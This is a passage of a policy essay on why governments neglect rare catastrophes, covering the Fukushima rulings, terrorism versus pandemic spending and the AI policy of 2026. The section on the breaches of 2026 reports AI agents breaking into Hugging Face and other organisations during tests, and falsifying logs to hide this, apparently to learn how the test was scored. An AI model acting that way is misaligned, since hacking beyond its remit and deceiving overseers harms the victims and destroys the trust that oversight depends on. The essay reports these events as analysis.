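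The Japan Times' *Government, Tepco ordered to pay ¥500 million in damages for Fukushima disaster* (2017) describes the early civil ruling, which blamed both defendants for failing to act on a risk they could have foreseen. Courts have been more favourable to the company's former executives. World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives* covers their first acquittal. The Supreme Court later made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final, finding that nobody could have predicted a tsunami of that size from the 2002 assessment, which experts had not considered reliable enough, Newsday (2025) reports. Shareholders had argued that TEPCO could at least have put an emergency power source on higher ground, according to Taipei Times (2025). The Tokyo High Court ruled that TEPCO should have respected the assessment but that the assessment did not legally oblige it to build defences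 quickly, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

The 2022 decision depended instead on whether an order from the minister would have prevented the accident, and the majority of the Supreme Court of Japan thought it would not have. In the majority's view, TEPCO would have built a seawall for the 15.7-metre wave it had calculated, which came over the site only from the southeast. The actual tsunami also came from the east, and the water around the main buildings was about twice as deep as predicted. The earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and released over 20 times as much energy as the one in the assessment. Lower courts still follow this decision. In September 2026 an Osaka court ordered TEPCO to pay evacuees but cleared the state, according to Adnkronos' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026).

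Justice Mamoru Miura dissented, arguing that safety required more than a wall, which would take years to build. He said TEPCO could have sealed the rooms that held the emergency power equipment much sooner and shut down the reactors in the meantime. Justice Hiroyuki Kanno, who sided with the majority, answered that before the accident no expert seems to have treated watertight rooms as a reliable defence. TEPCO had already made buildings more watertight after its 2002 review, which weakens this answer somewhat, though that work was designed for a much smaller wave.

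These rulings seriously challenge the claim that TEPCO ignored a clear prediction of the disaster, but they are weaker evidence that its caution was adequate. Safety engineers have to decide how much protection an unlikely event deserves, which is a different question from whether someone should go to prison for failing to foresee a particular event. Even Kanno thought that TEPCO and the state had been "excessively slow" to check the assessment and consider protective measures.

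### Allowing for hindsight

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias makes it seem that Smith foresaw the tsunami. If a great tsunami reaches Thailand about once in 600 years, the chance of one within six and a half years of his warning was only about 1%. If none had come in that time, people would probably remember him, if at all, as the official who emptied the hotels needlessly.

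Similarly, even if the Japanese assessment's 20% figure was exactly right, the chance of such an earthquake by March 2011 was only about 6%. The earthquake that struck was much larger than the one the committee had described, so the disaster didn't really confirm its forecast.

To judge officials fairly, we would need to know how many equally credible warnings came to nothing, and nobody seems to have counted them. One example is from Japan, where scientists in the late 1970s thought a great earthquake could strike the Tokai region, southwest of Tokyo, at any time. Japan has spent heavily on preparing for it since then, and it still hasn't happened. Smith later had to decide whether to issue a warning himself. In 2007, when he ran Thailand's new warning centre, an earthquake of magnitude 8.4 struck off Sumatra. He decided against an early alert, and three hours later his centre said on television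 that there was no cause for alarm, according to LIRNEasia's *Tsunami alert wasn't needed, says NDWC* (2007).

A warning can still be a good one if nothing happens, because most warnings of a 20% danger should be false alarms. Whether to act depends on the cost of the precaution and the size of the loss, and we can assess both using only what people knew at the time.

For Fukushima, Miura cited an international target under which an existing reactor should suffer severe core damage no more than once in 10,000 years. A 20% chance over 30 years is about 1 in 135 a year. Suppose a quarter of those earthquakes would happen close enough to flood the site, and that a sceptical manager saw only one chance in ten that the assessment was right. The yearly chance of a flood would be about 1 in 5,400. If half of such floods led to core damage, this one cause would take up nearly the whole allowance:

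1/135 × 1/4 × 1/10 × 1/2 = about 1 in 11,000

The figures of a quarter, a tenth and a half are invented. Justice Koichi Kusano argued in 2022 that the plant would probably have survived the smaller tsunami in the assessment, because an earthquake of that kind would have left the outside power supply working. But he admitted that this depended partly on luck, since on the day of the earthquake one reactor happened to be empty of fuel and another to be drawing power through its neighbour. An operator that needs that much luck has good reason to seal some doors against flooding, even if it doubts the forecast. The case for a large seawall in 2008 was much less clear.

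### Which explanations fit

Elections explain little in either case. TEPCO's managers were not elected, and the delegates in Wellington were mostly scientists and civil servants. Politicians may have influenced the decisions indirectly, because Japanese governments had promoted nuclear power for decades and Thai officials wanted to protect tourism. But there is no record in either case of an elected leader rejecting the precaution because the disaster would probably come after the next election.

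Immediate costs mattered more, and it was easy to identify who would pay them. Thai hotels lost guests within days of Smith's speech. TEPCO would have had to pay for construction and perhaps shut down reactors. An earthquake in 2007 had already closed all seven reactors at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. That closure may have crowded out other safety work, though the judgments don't establish this.

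At Fukushima, delay was easier to defend because the science was disputed. In the Indian Ocean, the experts who met in 2003 agreed about the threat but had neither the authority nor the money to act quickly. Crowding out fits the Indian Ocean case fairly well, since UNESCO's director-general said after the disaster that preparing people for such events had "not been given priority". Free riding may have contributed, but the minutes don't record any country refusing to pay because it expected others to.

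A private company, TEPCO, made the key decisions at Fukushima, so the case is only partly about governments. TEPCO had strong reasons to underestimate the potential loss from an accident. The law required it to arrange insurance or deposits of ¥120 billion per site, less than 1% of the damage that the Tokyo District Court later calculated. The state has since provided about ¥10 trillion in financial assistance. Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how much liability directors should bear for very unlikely but catastrophic accidents. If they bear almost none, the regulator has to represent everyone else whom an accident would harm, and Japan's regulator was too close to the industry to do that well.

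### How far the parallel with AI holds

The Japanese committee had three past earthquakes to count and still rated its confidence as slightly low. Researchers who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have no past catastrophes to count, so an official who doubts their figures has a better excuse than TEPCO did. The official also can't assume that the danger will stay the same from year to year, because AI systems keep changing, while a fault under the sea behaves much as it did a thousand years ago.

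Researchers can, however, test an AI system before a company releases it, whereas they cannot trigger an earthquake to measure the tsunami that follows. The test results are more like TEPCO's 2008 calculation than the sand left by the tsunami of 869, because they show what could happen under certain assumptions rather than what has happened. A company that dislikes the results can always question the assumptions and ask for more research.

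The closest similarity is that the company holding the evidence also decides what to do about it. TEPCO commissioned the 15.7-metre estimate and, according to Miura, apparently did not publish it before the accident, so outside experts had no chance to debate it. AI companies also run many of the most important tests on their own systems and decide how to respond to the results, while most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say. In Japan, the minister at least had the legal power to order a nuclear plant to make changes or shut down, whereas CAISI has no such power over AI companies.

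## Why terrorism gets more money than pandemics

Governments take some rare dangers seriously. The United States has spent heavily on preventing terrorism since hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. It has spent far less on preparing for pandemics, which have killed many more. The same elected officials set both budgets, so comparing the two can test some explanations for neglect.

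### The two budgets

The United States spent $2.8 trillion on counter-terrorism between 2002 and 2017, according to the Stimson Center's *First Full Accounting of US Counterterrorism Finds US has Spent $2.8 Trillion* (2018). The Fiscal Times (2018) reports that 60% of this was emergency and war spending by the Defense Department. Another $979 billion, or about $61 billion a year, went to homeland security, which is the fairer comparison with pandemic preparedness. The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) puts domestic counter-terrorism spending at $72 billion for 2016.

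Pandemic preparedness has no single budget, so the table shows the main programmes in the US health department. Congress settled the 2020 amounts in December 2019, just before Covid-19 spread.

| Programme | Fiscal 2020 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency grants to state and local health departments | $675 million | $735 million |
| Grants to prepare hospitals | $276 million | $305 million |
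| Development of vaccines and drugs | $562 million | $1,015 million |
| Project BioShield, which buys new vaccines and drugs | $735 million | $825 million |
| National stockpile of medical supplies | $705 million | $980 million |
| Pandemic influenza | $260 million | $315 million |
| Total | $3.2 billion | $4.2 billion |

These programmes leave out biomedical research and help for other countries, which would add a few billion dollars. But even if the 2020 total was twice as large, the counter-terrorism budget was still about eleven times larger. Pandemic and counter-terrorism spending also overlap. Congress created BioShield mainly to protect Americans from attacks with weapons such as anthrax and smallpox, and it greatly expanded the grants to health departments after somebody posted anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001. Those grants fell from about $940 million in 2002 to the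 $675 million in the table.

Jihadists killed 100 people in the United States between 2001 and 2016, or about six a year, according to The Independent's *US spent $2.8tn on counterterrorism*. That figure evidently excludes the attacks of 11 September. The mild influenza pandemic of 2009 killed roughly 12,500 Americans, about four times as many as all these attacks including 11 September. The 1918 pandemic killed about 675,000, the 1957 pandemic about 116,000 and the 1968 pandemic about 100,000. Pandemics therefore killed an average of 9,000 Americans a year over the century before Covid-19, although three-quarters of the deaths came from the 1918 outbreak and medicine has improved since. Covid-19 later killed more than 1.1 million.

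### Mueller and Stewart's cost-benefit test

In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) asked how many attacks the extra money would have to prevent to be worth spending. They estimate that annual spending on domestic counter-terrorism was about $25 billion before 11 September and had risen by $75 billion a decade later, in 2010 dollars. The increase consists of $50 billion for federal agencies, $15 billion for intelligence on threats at home, and $10 billion for state and local governments. It excludes the cost of the wars and the time passengers lose in airport queues.

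They then assumed a loss for each kind of attack, covering deaths, damage and economic disruption. For 11 September, the loss is $200 billion, of which only $20 billion is for lives. Dividing $75 billion by the loss gives the number of attacks that the extra spending must prevent:

| Attack | Assumed loss | Attacks to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 750 a year |
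| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 150 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 15 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 1 every 3 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 1 every 13 years |
| Nuclear bomb in central New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 67 years |

Mueller and Stewart's earlier article, *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), gives a more dramatic figure. They wrote that the spending would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year that each did $100 million of damage, but that is the number that would have to occur without the spending. Since they assumed the spending removes 45% of the risk, it would have to stop only 750 of them, which is still implausibly many.

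Mueller and Stewart argue that even if security measures are the reason attacks are rare, the spending prevents too little damage to justify it. Only 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States came to light in the twelve years after 11 September. If each had done as much damage as the Boston bombing, the losses would have averaged $2.3 billion a year, about 3% of the extra spending. Security measures could also have deterred people who never formed a plot, but there were few plots in the months after 11 September, before most of the new measures were in place. A determined attacker who can't get into an airport can also choose a crowded street. The count could miss plots that were foiled in secret, but officials have usually been eager to publicise the plots they stop.

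This answer is strong for small attacks but weaker for the largest. Nobody can count the nuclear plots that never began, and preventing one every 67 years would be enough to justify the spending. Mueller and Stewart reply that someone who fears nuclear terrorism should spend the money on preventing it, not on general protection. That seems right, and some existing spending passes their test anyway. The FBI's $3 billion counter-terrorism budget would be worthwhile if it stopped one attack like 11 September every 60 years.

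However, much of the evidence of overspending comes from the same people. Mueller is a fellow at the Cato Institute, and the Stimson Center's *Stimson Study Group on Counterterrorism Spending* lists him as a member.

At the official value of $10 million per life, the $3.2 billion for pandemics would pay for itself by saving 320 people a year, less than 4% of the average annual toll over the previous century. The $72 billion for counter-terrorism would have to save 7,200 people a year. A study for the Department of Homeland Security recommended valuing each death from terrorism at about $15 million. The Cato Institute calculates that this lowers the number to 4,800 a year, still more than the number of people killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001.

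### Vivid disasters and outrage

In *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007), Sunstein examined why Americans responded so differently to the two risks. The Iraq war had already cost the United States more than it was expected to pay under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty it refused to join. He argued that Americans were roughly weighing costs and benefits, and that they expected action against terrorism to protect them soon at an acceptable cost, but action on climate change to cost a lot and mostly help other people later.

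According to Sunstein, four things distort how people compare terrorism with climate change. People can easily recall 11 September, but no climate disaster was as memorable. They feel outrage at a terrorist, whereas climate change has no such culprit. They also neglect probabilities and give little weight to distant harm.

Pandemics may get less money than terrorism because few Americans before 2020 remembered a severe one, and because a virus provokes less outrage, having no motive that people can resent. Short-sightedness can't explain the difference, since a pandemic could start next winter.

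Security officials also appear to have neglected probabilities. Mueller and Stewart describe a method that the Department of Homeland Security often used to choose which targets to protect. Staff gave each target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one, then added the points instead of multiplying them. A target that staff thought had no chance of being attacked could therefore score 80 and rank above one with 50 points for vulnerability and consequences and the full 20 for likelihood.

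### What people think the government owes them

Voters might favour counter-terrorism because they overestimate how many people terrorists kill. *Priorities for Preventive Action* (Friedman, 2019) tested this before Covid-19 with a survey of 3,000 Americans about 100 dangers to life. Respondents saw two randomly chosen dangers at a time. Depending on the question, they picked the one that had killed more Americans in the previous year, was more unfair to its victims, or deserved more federal money. Each danger's score was the share of its comparisons in which respondents picked it.

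People were fairly well informed about how many deaths each danger causes. They gave the right answer in 72% of the comparisons, and the correlation between their ranking and the real death tolls was 0.82. But these beliefs had little to do with their spending priorities. A danger that scored 10 points higher on unfairness scored about 4 points higher on spending priority. For the government's responsibility to protect people, the increase was 3.4 points. For perceived harm, it was only 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

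The table shows how terrorism, pandemics and AI ranked out of 100 in Friedman's results.

| Danger | Deaths last year | Harm in a disastrous year | Unfairness | Government responsibility | Spending priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 51 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Biological terrorism | 85 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Pandemics | 82 | 22 | 15 | 19 | 37 |
| Artificial intelligence | 96 | 97 | 93 | 69 | 88 |

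Respondents ranked terrorism third for spending, although they did not think it kills many people and ranked it near bicycle accidents for deaths. Biological terrorism and pandemics could spread the same disease, and respondents thought both had killed very few people, but biological terrorism, which has an enemy behind it, ranked 23 places higher for spending.

This is good evidence that mistaken beliefs about ordinary death tolls do not explain the gap. It is less convincing for rare disasters, because last year's deaths are a poor measure of a danger that kills nobody in most years. When asked about a particularly disastrous year, respondents ranked terrorism ten places above pandemics, which looks like a serious mistake after Covid-19. Friedman found that this ranking predicted priorities less well than judgments of unfairness or responsibility. But the survey shows only correlations,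 and people may call a danger unfair to justify spending they already support.

Voters' values can't explain the size of the gap either. Terrorism won 80% of its spending comparisons and pandemics won 59%, which doesn't obviously account for a terrorism budget more than ten times as large. Cancer and heart disease ranked above terrorism, and war ranked only 24th, so federal budgets often differ from what people say they want.

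### Agencies, contractors and blame

After the attacks of 2001, Congress created a Department of Homeland Security and a new agency to screen airline passengers. The staff and contractors of these organisations now have an interest in keeping the money. Analysts who depend on them may find it easier to propose ways of controlling a danger than to ask how large it is. This helps to explain why the spending lasted, but not why it began, since most of these organisations grew out of the first response. Pandemic preparedness also has agencies and contractors, including vaccine companies, but they are smaller, and the contractors sell mostly to other customers.

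Politicians also fear blame for failing to stop an enemy. Mueller and Stewart cite the journalist James Fallows, who noted that nobody can prove that a supporter of more security is wrong. If no attack comes, the measures seem to have worked, and if one does, the country seems to need more of them. A politician who wanted to spend less would take the blame for any later attack. After a pandemic, people can also blame the virus, a foreign government or neighbours who broke the rules.

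Politicians may exaggerate the danger to themselves of being blamed for an attack. After a bomber killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon in 1983, Ronald Reagan withdrew the troops and easily won re-election the next year. Mueller and Stewart estimate that Britain, Canada and Australia spend less than half as much on homeland security as the United States, in proportion to their size. This has done no apparent harm to their leaders. If blame alone drove the spending, these countries should have spent more.

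### What short terms and rarity can't explain

The president's four-year term and the official discount rates are the same for terrorism and pandemics. Large attacks and severe pandemics are also both rare. Neither short terms nor rarity can therefore explain the gap alone. They could still hold down spending on both threats, but outrage and blame could be strong enough to overcome them for terrorism.

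A modified version of the electoral explanation is still plausible. Short terms in office could favour counter-terrorism because voters are more likely to judge a president on it than on pandemic preparedness before the next election. A president can expect a small terrorist attack in almost any term. The United States has had five pandemics in about a century, so the chance that a new one starts during a given term is roughly one in five, and the chance of a severe one is lower.

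Work on terrorism may also have crowded out work on other risks. Mueller and Stewart suggest that the Department of Homeland Security might have limited the losses from Hurricane Katrina if it had not been preoccupied with terrorism. Planning for a no-deal Brexit displaced pandemic work in Britain in a similar way. But crowding out doesn't explain why terrorism became the urgent concern.

### Whether Covid-19 produced lasting preparedness

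Preparing for pandemics still got little money after Covid-19, which suggests that the lack of a bad pandemic in recent memory was not the only reason. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that about 15 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021. Governments spent trillions of dollars in response, but mainly on relief and on fighting the outbreak already under way.

The American programmes in the table grew by about 30% between 2020 and 2024, but inflation offset most of the increase. In 2022 the Biden administration asked for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress did not provide it. By contrast, counter-terrorism spending in 2017 was still eleven times its 2001 level, according to the Stimson Center, though that figure includes war spending.

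American policy then moved further away from preparedness. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO and from negotiations on a pandemic treaty. That August his health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth almost $500 million. In its 2026 budget request, the administration proposed ending the emergency grants to hospitals and state health departments and cutting the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention roughly in half. But Congress kept that agency's budget roughly level, so the cuts were not settled national policy.

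Other countries did more through the WHO, whose members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 after a committee vote of 124 to none, with 11 abstentions. Participating manufacturers will aim to supply the WHO with 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments they make during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. But governments left the detailed rules for sharing samples of new pathogens, and the products made from them, to a later annex. The agreement also needs 60 ratifications to take effect, and it has no penalties for countries that break it.

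Money has been harder to agree on. The WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare. The Pandemic Fund, set up in 2022 to help fill the gap, had only about $3 billion in pledges by late 2024, to cover several years. Britain held a large national pandemic exercise in autumn 2025, and its AI security package includes new money for biosecurity. But an exercise gives little protection unless the government acts on its lessons, which Britain did not fully do after Exercise Cygnus.

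Covid-19 left some lasting improvements, including faster vaccine technology and more wastewater monitoring. But a vivid disaster with millions of deaths did not produce anything like the response to 11 September. One plausible reason is that there was no enemy. Another is that lockdowns and vaccines became partisan issues, so people who remember the pandemic equally well can disagree about whether the government did too little or too much.

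### Which danger AI catastrophe resembles

An AI catastrophe that began as an accident would have more in common with a pandemic than with terrorism. It could spread across borders, so each country's precautions would help protect the others. Prevention would depend on technical work that few voters see, and strict measures would impose costs on ordinary businesses. People would have no enemy to resent beforehand, though they might be angry at the company responsible afterwards.

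The threat from someone using AI to build a weapon would be more like terrorism than a pandemic. Police and intelligence agencies already exist to stop such people, and a minister who ignored a warning would have trouble escaping blame. AI catastrophe differs from both terrorism and pandemics because it has no past cases and because states could gain a lot by developing AI faster.

In Friedman's survey, AI ranked 88th for spending, one place below benign tumours. The survey predates the chatbots that made AI familiar to most people, so the ranking is probably out of date. The difference between biological terrorism and pandemics may be a better guide. It suggests that governments will pay for protection against people who misuse AI sooner than against systems that escape control. Britain's AI security package fits this pattern, since it gives far more to biosecurity and cyber defence than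 to investigating AI agents that go rogue.

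## Whether short horizons still matter if the danger is only years away

Short terms and high discount rates can explain why a government ignores a danger decades away, but they explain much less if advanced AI arrives while today's leaders are still in office, as some forecasters expect.

### When advanced AI could arrive

One of the earliest dates comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and better than people at nearly all mental work by the end of that year. The writers thought 2027 was the most likely single year but expected these advances would probably take somewhat longer. By late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put his own estimate at around 2030.

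Other forecasters have asked about different achievements, which makes their dates hard to compare.

| Forecast | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | AI better than the best human programmers | 2027 as the most likely year |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2025 | AI that outcompetes any software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks | About a 23% chance by the end of 2030 |
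| AI Impacts survey of researchers, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines that could fully automate every occupation | 50% chance by 2116 |

The last two rows describe nearly the same achievement, but their dates are 69 years apart. An official who wants a late date can therefore find one in the same survey that contains an early one.

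None of these is a forecast of catastrophe, since companies might make very capable systems safe, or a dangerous system might do no serious harm for years. But an official doesn't need to accept the earliest date to worry about the current term. Researchers surveyed in 2023 saw a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at everything by 2047, but they still saw a 10% chance that this would happen by 2027.

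### What a four-year horizon leaves of the $10 trillion

With the danger spread evenly over 20 years, a four-year horizon cut the value of the imaginary country's measure from $10 trillion to $2 trillion. Discounting at 7% takes off less than a quarter of that, because no loss within the term is more than four years away:

$2 trillion ÷ 1.07⁴ = $1.5 trillion

The answer changes with the timing of the danger.

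| When the danger falls | Share within the term | Value left | Least value left at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 10 years | 40% | $4 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| Evenly over 20 years | 20% | $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Evenly over 100 years | 4% | $400 billion | $305 billion |
| Entirely in years 5 to 10 | None | Nothing | Nothing |

Defenders of the electoral explanation could reasonably cite the last row as an exception. A leader who was sure that AI would become dangerous just after she left office could ignore the danger completely, even though it was only six years away. But the forecasts are much too uncertain for anyone to be sure of that. If she sees even a 1 in 20 chance that the danger will come during her term, the measure is still worth $500 billion to her before discounting.

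The expected loss is also large at the low risk estimates that sceptics prefer. The lowest forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was a 0.08% chance of losing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. If such a catastrophe killed a tenth of Americans, the expected loss would be about 27,000 American lives, or $272 billion. Spending $100 million a year for four years would pay for itself if it reduced that risk by one part in 680.

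So if the danger could come soon, neither a four-year horizon nor a 7% discount rate brings the sum close to zero. But Fudenberg and Koh found that a high rate can still encourage a race.

However, this calculation assumes a leader cares about every life lost during her term. The voting studies suggest she may care about votes instead, and Healy and Malhotra found that preparedness won none even when its benefits came quickly. That version of the electoral explanation doesn't depend on when the danger arrives, so forecasts of danger within a few years can't refute it. They do weaken it in one respect, because unlike the tsunami that follows a neglected sea wall, which a politician can expect to survive, an AI catastrophe could kill her and her family. If she believed the risk over the next few years was substantial, she should worry out of self-interest alone.

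### What leaders say they believe

Perhaps leaders don't believe the estimates. Many have acknowledged that AI could be very dangerous, but that doesn't mean they accept a probability such as 5% or 10%.

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognized AI's potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but gave no probability. A few days earlier Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had said that humanity could lose control of AI in the most unlikely but extreme cases, but that people didn't need to lose sleep over it. He gave no number either, but he presumably meant a probability well below 5%.

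Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a budget conference in May 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning the following year, whereas officials had once expected this around 2050. Six months later, the Commission proposed delaying some of the EU's AI rules. The delay mainly concerned uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, not the most advanced models. Still, the proposal suggests that a leader can accept that advanced AI is very near without treating it as an emergency.

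American officials disagree, at least in public. Trump has repeatedly called the warnings a "hoax" (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). His vice-president, JD Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Jay Clayton, whom Trump put in charge of AI policy in October 2026, said that "the risk of not being first is high" (LBC, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy*, 2026). In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, spoke of guarding against risks that the United States shares with China and of keeping human judgment in command of the technology (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay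 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump's words support the view that he rejects the estimates, whereas Vance's answer fits a government that takes the danger seriously but feels trapped by a rival. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, at the White House in September, said AI must always remain "under human control". His remark doesn't show how likely he thinks people are to lose that control.

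Some second-hand evidence about legislators comes from If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, written by campaigners who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They cite an unnamed policy adviser who said in June 2025 that Congress generally didn't believe AI companies that claimed to be working on superintelligence. They also say politicians often expect engineers to solve the problem, while people in the industry expect regulation to solve it. If so, each group could accept that the danger is real and still feel no need to act.

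By late 2026 some members of Congress clearly believed the AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to treat AI as a national emergency and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Legislators had also heard estimates from the industry. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, though that phrase could cover much more than AI catastrophe.

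Public statements are fairly poor evidence of whether leaders believe AI could cause a catastrophe. A leader who wants to race to develop AI has a reason to call the danger a hoax, and leaders can sign a declaration about catastrophic harm without giving anything up. How a government responds to new evidence of danger should reveal more.

### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running programs and using websites. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time, and they falsified logs to hide what they were doing, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find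 out how the test was scored.

Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three organizations during tests that were supposed to be harmless. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

These events were very small compared with an AI catastrophe, and nobody seems to have been hurt. But they gave governments real cases, which they had lacked before, of AI systems doing serious things that their developers had not intended. An official who had distrusted surveys of researchers could now read reports of what the systems had done. The reports don't show that AI will kill anybody, but they should at least have made loss of control easier to imagine.

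### How governments responded

The main American response was an agreement between Trump and six companies in September. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times. The agreement seems to have no legal force. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that nothing the government has released assigns anyone to enforce it.

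Senators tried to write something stronger. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws on AI. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September almost no time was left before the November elections. Two weeks later, the bipartisan talks had stalled.

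The White House had already shown how it might treat a binding law. In February it wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, and called the bill "unfixable". The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days, and would have allowed whistleblowers to sue (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). It passed a Utah House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

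The race is a poor explanation for this opposition, as it is for CAISI's small budget. The administration may have objected to different rules in each state, whatever the rules were. But if it had been very worried about the danger, we would expect it to propose a similar national law.

Some governments had acted before the breaches. A law California adopted in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start fining them. These laws show that a legislature can act on a danger without waiting for an accident, but they are modest and mostly require companies to assess risks and explain their plans. They also cover events much smaller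 than an AI catastrophe. California counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree which ones to pass on. Two months later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

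Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the agreement Xi and Joe Biden made in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it applies to military uses of AI, so it would do little about a company's system that escaped control during a test.

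### AI in the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. AI seems to have played a part. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and AP reports that people overwhelmingly wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

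It is less clear that people voted with catastrophe in mind. The NBC question combined AI with data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, and many voters dislike data centres for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Only 23% called the issue crucial, and another 33% called it major. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that voters were more concerned about the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

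TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults that helps to separate these worries. It found that 65% of Americans opposed having a data centre in their community. When asked why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres, but a town that blocks a data centre to save water does little about AI catastrophe, since the company can build elsewhere.

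Both sides also spent money. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares two groups that tried to influence the result.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Prominent backers | Anthropic and Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen and other technology investors |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
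| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

The second group's better success rate means little, because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats. Its most striking victory came in June, when it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. But Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, won a House seat. A politician could reasonably conclude from these results that supporting AI regulation is popular with voters but attracts well-funded opponents.

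### What has happened since the elections

More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her version would also require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Other legislators want companies to keep a "kill switch" that can stop their systems.

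None of this was law by early December. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each house, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that both parties support some safety rules for the most advanced models, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

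Some opponents object on grounds that don't depend on how large the danger is. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that a president with the power to shut down AI models could use it against companies whose output he dislikes. It calls for a clear threshold for government action and for a judge to hear the case. The concern is serious for emergency government powers but much less so for rules that make companies report incidents.

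### Which explanations fit the events of 2026

Each explanation leads us to expect something different from a government that suddenly receives vivid evidence of a danger.

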